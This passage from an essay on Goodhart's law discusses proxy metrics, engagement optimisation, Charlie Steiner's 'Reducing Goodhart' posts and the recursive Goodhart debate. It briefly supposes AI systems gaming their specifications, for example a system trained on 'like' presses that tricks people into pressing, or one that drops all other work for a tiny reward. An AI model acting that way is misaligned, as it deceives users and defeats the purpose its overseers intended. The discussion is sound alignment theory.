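The reply works best as a defence of using metrics, which Nguyen doesn't oppose. A department can campaign for 5% more posts without coming to believe that posts are what the humanities are for. Nguyen is harder to answer on fitness trackers, where the metric may motivate people only if they really care about it. Whether they are better off then depends on what they would have done otherwise. Counting steps probably helps someone who would have stayed on the sofa, but someone who would have found a sport she loved loses a good deal.

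### Would I maximise this myself?

A principal can test whether they endorse a specification by asking, "Would I maximise this myself, without limit?" A school authority would answer no for test scores if it imagined a school that had given up everything else to raise them. The answer is also no for time spent on a feed and steps per day. Answering requires no data or knowledge of the agent, and asking the question would have exposed the problem with the Texarkana contract before anyone signed it. Some of the hypocrites Kerr describes would say yes, so the question can also expose them if they answer honestly.

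The test can't catch errors the principal doesn't foresee. Someone who wants diamonds may sincerely endorse making as many as possible and still train an agent that makes clear quartz. The engineer who forgot about lava would have approved of her reward function, because she was imagining a world of dirt and grass. In both cases the principal endorses what they think the specification means, but it rewards something else in a situation they haven't considered.

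The test also rejects many harmless specifications. Nearly every good thing fails it when taken alone, because people want other things as well. A woman who sleeps six hours a night might benefit from an app that encourages her to sleep longer, but longer sleep fails the test because she would hate to sleep for sixteen. Even reading ability fails, since the authority wouldn't want children to give up music, sport and friends to read slightly better.

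When people endorse a goal only in moderation, it is more useful to ask whether they would still want the result at the level the agent is likely to reach. A bedtime app, for example, is unlikely to get anyone to sleep for sixteen hours. But answering this question requires an estimate of the agent's power, and for a very capable agent it is nearly the same as asking whether people would want the goal taken to its extreme.

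Value capture causes the opposite mistake. The couple with the fitness trackers might now say they would happily maximise their steps, so the measure would pass because it had already changed them. The academic who judges his work by citations would give the right answer but go on acting as before. It therefore helps to ask people the question before they start using the measure, and to compare their answers with what they do. Whether the couple's new answer is a mistake depends on the separate question of whether endorsement determines what the goal is.

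### Harm under light pressure

If a measure fails the test, pursuing it to an extreme would be bad, but the test doesn't identify where the harm begins. That depends partly on the starting point, as in the example of the two teachers with 10 and 20 hours on tested skills.

Optimising a noisy but otherwise sound measure usually does harm only under strong pressure, because a search has to be wide before it finds the worst errors. In the earlier example with rare large errors, results got worse only after the search covered about 130 options, or 3.9 nats. A measure the principal would not accept as a goal can do harm under much weaker pressure, because it can conflict with the principal's goal even among ordinary options. Suppose a feed can show a user either a calm post, which she would value at 1 and read for ten seconds, or an infuriating one, which she would value at −1 and read for a minute.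 Choosing at random gives an average value of 0. Always choosing the post she would read for longer gives −1, and this takes only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, of pressure.

A small bonus can also have a large effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study agents for whom the burden of work depends only on the total attention they give to all their tasks. Suppose a teacher like this is content to work 30 hours for a fixed wage, and splits them equally between tested skills and the rest because the head asks her to. If the value to the children is again the product of the hours, it is 15 × 15 = 225. She finds the two kinds of teaching equally tiring, so even a penny for each test point gives her a reason to move all 30 hours to the tested skills, which reduces the value to zero. Most teachers care what they teach and wouldn't do this for a penny, but an AI system with no preference between two ways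 of working might switch entirely to one of them for an equally small reward.

### A disowned measure as a signal

A platform might accept that reading time isn't the goal and use it only as a signal. Whether this is safe depends on how the platform uses it. Training a feed to repeat whatever held people's attention would teach it to show infuriating posts, much as training on test scores taught the tutoring program to drill.

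It is safer to use the measure as evidence of something people do endorse. Milli and colleagues mention an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it matches and predicts users' stated preferences. This is useful because platforms have a lot of engagement data but very few survey answers. For example, a survey might find that people who linger over a recipe want more recipes 80% of the time, while those who linger over a political quarrel want more quarrels 30% of the time. The feed could then treat lingering as a reason to show more recipes and fewer quarrels. Another method they mention uses whether people come back to the platform, on the assumption that returning reflects what they value better than a click does.

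The system then optimises for the predicted survey answer, which is a better proxy but still a proxy. This could go wrong if, as the re-ranked tweets suggest, people ask for a feed with no criticism of their own side.

People may start to pursue a measure even if it was published only for information. The United Nations ranks countries by its Human Development Index. According to Nguyen, who draws on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind the index published it with a long report and a clear warning that the ranking grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in moving up the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward.

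## Whether there must be a true goal to miss

A government's climb up the Human Development Index can only be a failure if the government or its people wanted something else that the ranking didn't measure. Every theorem so far has also assumed such a goal. In the formulas it was *G*, a value attached to each option, and the only difficulty was that nobody could observe it directly.

### Several models of one person

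In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five forum posts, Charlie Steiner denies that people have a true goal of this kind. He had meant to write about AI designs that avoid Goodhart's law, but became convinced that framing the problem this way was leading him to talk nonsense.

He rejects a framing he calls "Absolute Goodhart". On this view, people have true values *V*, and an AI system learns a proxy *U*. Unless *U* matches *V* exactly, strong optimisation of *U* leads to states where the two diverge. A system that learns human values must therefore hit a tiny target or do harm.

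Steiner objects that a person is a physical system with no list of values written inside it. To work out what someone wants, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, what to do if she says different things at different times, and how to extend her choices to situations she has never faced. Observers can reasonably decide these things differently and get different answers.

Suppose a man wants to survive but drives despite the risk. His behaviour fits two interpretations. One is that survival is his goal, and he drives because driving is normal and he has a poor feel for statistics. The other is that driving is reasonable and his goal is more complicated than survival.

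He grants that Goodhart's law works well in familiar stories. In one, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. It is obvious that the trainers wanted a clean pool, because almost any sensible model of them includes that preference. The story therefore doesn't show that they have a complete set of true values.

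### Competent preferences

Steiner's first replacement for true values is the *competent preference*. Someone has a competent preference for two bananas over one if treating her as an agent with that preference helps predict what she does in many circumstances. He suggests measuring this by how many bits a model of the person gains in predicting her behaviour, minus the bits needed to describe the model.

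Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee 20 times. Without knowing anything about her, an observer needs 20 bits to record her choices. If she picks tea 18 times, a model that gives tea a 90% chance reduces this to about 9.4 bits, saving 10.6. If describing the preference takes 5 bits, the net saving is 5.6 bits. If she picks tea only 11 times, and her choice depends on how the waiter phrases the question, the best such model saves about 0.1 bits but still takes 5 to describe. She may still say that she prefers tea, but the preference isn't competent.

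A person can have a competent preference without satisfying it. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time can competently prefer two, provided this preference helps to explain how they have reacted. A competent preference need not be important either, since people can be consistent about trivial things even when they are confused about what they care about most.

Competent preferences also conflict. Someone may want both bacon and a slim figure, so any outcome will go against one of these preferences. Steiner calls a preference *one-sided* when the evidence for it is overwhelming, as with the trainers' preference for a clean pool. An AI system that violates a one-sided preference has clearly done something bad.

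This covers most of the standard examples, but Steiner admits that it misses some important ones. For example, an AI system might have an incentive to produce proposals that people can't judge competently. Similar people would then disagree about a proposal, or change their minds depending on which arguments they heard first. Nobody has a competent preference against the proposal, yet something still seems to have gone wrong.

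### Preferences about being modelled

Steiner explains such cases by *meta-preferences*, which include preferences about how others should interpret one's preferences. For example, people want an interpreter to treat some of their behaviour as addiction or bias, and to settle conflicts between their wishes sensibly.

Suppose an AI system learns what is good from when people press a "like" button. The model that best predicts the presses may treat anything that gets the button pressed as good, including tricking people into pressing it. A model of people as fallible agents may predict the presses less well, but it can represent the difference between a good outcome and one people merely labelled good. People would want the system to use the second model.

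The same applies to conflicts. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, and is sure he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar. He would also object to an AI system that settled every close moral question by choosing the answer that led to the most paperclips, even if he couldn't fault any single answer.

One of Steiner's meta-preferences, to stay in conditions where different models of him roughly agree, matters especially for optimisation. He imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If all ten rate an ordinary meal 8, the strange meal has the higher average, 101.8 against 8, but its median and lowest ratings are both 2.

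He argues that if one of the models were true and nobody knew which, it would be right to average the ratings, weighted by probability. Since none is uniquely true, he says, people are free to give more weight to the pessimistic ones. This contrast is probably too sharp. Someone who believes in true values could also distrust a rating of 1,000, just as Smith and Winkler's decision maker adjusts a noisy estimate towards what is normal.

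### Failure as conflict between models

Steiner can now restate the law without *V*. In his "Relative Goodhart", the proxy is one model of what people want, and it is compared with the other reasonable models, especially those that come to mind when people talk about their values. Optimising for the proxy fails when the results are bad according to the other models.

The school authority, for example, has spent years choosing whatever raised test scores, so a model in which it simply wants high scores fits its past decisions. But at least three other models fit them too. The table gives some invented ratings.

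| Plan | Wants high scores | Wants good readers | Wants a rounded education | Wants happy children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One more reading lesson a day | 65 | 60 | 52 | 45 |
| Practice papers all day | 95 | 35 | 10 | 5 |

An agent that optimises for high scores chooses practice papers, which the other three models rank below carrying on as now. Under absolute Goodhart, the verdict on practice papers is the same whichever of the three is the true goal. But two of the three rank the extra reading lesson above carrying on as now, and one ranks it below. On the absolute view, the lesson is either good or bad, and the authority may not know which. On the relative view, there may be no further fact to discover, only the question of how the authority would want the disagreement settled.

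Steiner thinks this makes the problem more tractable, because people can compare models with each other but not with unknown true values. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he describes the aim as landing somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of acceptable values instead of hitting a single point.

### Where the proposal falls short

*Goodhart: Endgame* also says that it does not sketch a solution to the alignment problem. Steiner doesn't know how to make an AI system pick out models of people as agents from everything else it knows about the world. He also doesn't know how to turn people's views about how they want to be understood into changes in the way the system learns.

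Another unsolved problem is how to compare preferences between models that divide up the world differently. His liking for dancing belongs to a model in which a day consists of activities, and his liking for sugar belongs to one in which it consists of momentary sensations. The table avoids this problem by rating everything out of 100. We need only the order within each column to reject the practice papers, but we would need a common scale to average the columns and decide about the reading lesson.

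The proposal is also circular, since an observer has to use some model of people to learn how they want to be modelled. Steiner accepts this and says that the process has to start somewhere, if only to identify humans, rather than evolution, as the source of the values. But he also describes how a bad start could sustain itself, because a system that models people badly may take their reactions as confirmation that it is doing well.

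A commenter on the closing post noted that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. A rule to stay in familiar conditions, where the models agree, doesn't help to choose among such options.

### Two defences of the usual picture

A commenter on Steiner's introduction argued that Goodhart's law can assume, for the sake of argument, that people have true values. On this view the law is an impossibility result, and such a result is stronger if it holds even under assumptions that favour the other side. It shows that using a proxy is dangerous even in the best case, where people do have true values. If they have none, the difficulty remains and may get worse.

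This is a good defence of using *V* in a warning, but a weaker defence of the pessimistic conclusion, because dropping the assumption of a single true goal also changes what counts as success. Many different systems could land in a fuzzy blob, even though only one value function would match a single point. The law isn't strictly an impossibility result either, since the theorems on noisy measures include cases where optimising a proxy heavily works well.

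The same commenter thought Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner replied that he was criticising the habit of judging an AI system by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. He saw how to define misalignment without such a function as the open question.

In another discussion, a critic argued that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI system is aligned with her, and so no alignment problem. He added that, besides observing people's behaviour, we can infer a lot about what they probably want from the fact that humans evolved, and could infer more from knowledge of their brains.

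Steiner replied that knowing humans evolved helps only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and learning that takes the same kind of interpretation. He was also not persuaded by the feeling that there must be a fact of the matter, because many combinations of goals and errors can explain the same behaviour.

The critic is right that misalignment requires some facts about what people want, but those facts needn't settle every case. On all three of the different accounts of the authority in the table, practice papers all day would be worse than carrying on. That is enough to call a system that imposes all-day practice papers misaligned. There may be no such fact about the extra reading lesson, in which case there is also no fact about whether a system that adds it has failed.

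### Recursive Goodhart

The blogger nostalgebraist finds a similar difficulty in arguments against maximising. To convince someone that it's better not to maximise a proxy, one has to show that maximising it leads to worse results. This requires a standard for judging results, and any standard has Goodhart problems of its own if one looks closely enough.

Suppose Alice follows cautious rules of thumb and wins $100, while Bob calculates the best possible plan from a faulty model of the world and wins $60. Alice did better only if more money is better, so anyone who uses the example to recommend caution has conceded that there is "some function whose global optimum is the one true target".

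Brendan Long, commenting on Kaj_Sotala's (2020) *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, wrote that the post under discussion skipped a step. Someone who gives to a COVID-19 charity wants fewer people to catch the disease. The charity could reduce the official figures by bribing people not to report cases, but this shows only that the goal is hard to measure, not that it doesn't exist.

Kaj_Sotala answered that fewer cases are probably also a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society. Anyone who keeps asking what each goal is for will probably reach something that isn't well defined. Demski, who also took part, explained "recursive" by saying that whenever people write down a true goal next to a proxy, they have probably written down two proxies, one better than the other. They can keep writing better proxies or try to manage without an explicit function.

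Another commenter remembered a professor who didn't mind that students studied past papers to pass. The professor thought that anyone intelligent enough to cheat on a good exam could have passed it honestly. If so, a proxy can be safe to pursue, and the regress does no harm in that case. But recognising such an exam requires a view about what students should know.

An argument against maximising doesn't have to name one function to maximise instead. Carrying on as now is better than practice papers under each of three accounts of what the authority wants, so the argument doesn't depend on which account is correct. The quantiliser's guarantee is more general, because it limits expected harm for any way of measuring harm. Both arguments still compare better and worse results, so nostalgebraist is right that a standard is needed. But accepting a standard for comparing two results doesn't commit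 anyone to pursuing it without limit.

### How much of a goal the theorems use

Neth takes the opposite approach to Steiner. He starts with a true utility function, then shows how little of it his conditions use by checking which changes to the function leave each condition intact.

| Condition | Changes that leave it intact | What has to be settled about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | A new zero point or unit | How large the differences in value are |
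| Actual Balance | Any change that keeps the order of the states | Which states are better than which |
| Minimal Balance | Any change that keeps the same states at the top | Which states are best |

Actual Balance is the condition under which fully optimising a proxy leaves things worse than at the start. According to Neth, the ordering it uses can be incomplete. In his example with happiness *x* and beauty *y*, someone only has to judge the start, (3, 3), better than every feasible state without beauty. She needn't be able to compare the other states with each other.

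Minimal Balance, the condition that the proxy misses the best outcome, uses even less. In this example, a function that gave the best state a value of 1 and every other state 0 would satisfy it. But it may be the harder condition to check in practice, because Steiner's models could easily all rank practice papers all day below the present and still differ on the best possible school.

These results answer people who doubt that value comes in precise amounts. They don't fully answer Steiner, whose models of a person can rank the same states differently. Neth also keeps the features, the budget and the starting point fixed, but two models of a person may not use the same features to describe the world.

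But his example allows for considerable disagreement about the order. Suppose people agree on the features but not on how much happiness matters, so each has the goal *wx* + *y* with a different positive weight *w*. The start is worth 3*w* + 3, and the end, with *x* at about 4.25 and no beauty, is worth 4.25*w*. The end is worse than the start for anyone whose weight is below about 2.4. For weights between 2.4 and 19, the end is better than the start but is still not the best state. Only someone who gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty should be content to maximise happiness alone.

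### The least the law needs

Two quantities can stop moving together even if nobody has a goal, as when scores on two tests drift apart. Calling this a failure means judging the result to be worse than the old relation gave reason to expect. That judgement requires a standard for comparing the actual and expected outcomes, but not a complete ranking of all possible worlds.

Some of the formal results need more than a ranking of the options. The theorems about noisy measures concern the average goal value of the options that pass a cut-off, and that average depends on how far apart the values are as well as on their order.

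The principal's considered endorsement can be the standard for judging whether optimisation has gone wrong. An education authority can, on reflection, reject a school that only does practice papers, even if it has no view about the ideal school. It can also disown some of its past decisions, but a model fitted only to those decisions can't be used to identify which ones.

However, what people endorse can change. Demski thinks that a function that roughly represents someone's preferences is harmless in itself, but that keeping it after those preferences have changed carries a risk much like Goodhart's. This is a reason to judge by what people endorse now. But in the case of the couple with the fitness trackers, the measure itself may have caused the change, which is a reason to judge by what they endorsed before. It may help to ask which kinds of change people would accept on reflection, although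 this raises Steiner's circularity again. In some cases, someone else affected by the result can also call it worse, as a pupil could in a school that taught only practice papers.

Sometimes no such standpoint is available. David Manheim, in the discussion of recursive Goodhart, describes a child in a sweet shop who has a dollar and wants everything. Whatever the child buys, they will have a tantrum afterwards about not having bought something else. Manheim says the child's desires aren't coherent enough for any choice to satisfy them, so the child hasn't picked the wrong goal. If the child had bought as many sweets as possible, the tantrum wouldn't show that counting sweets was a bad proxy.
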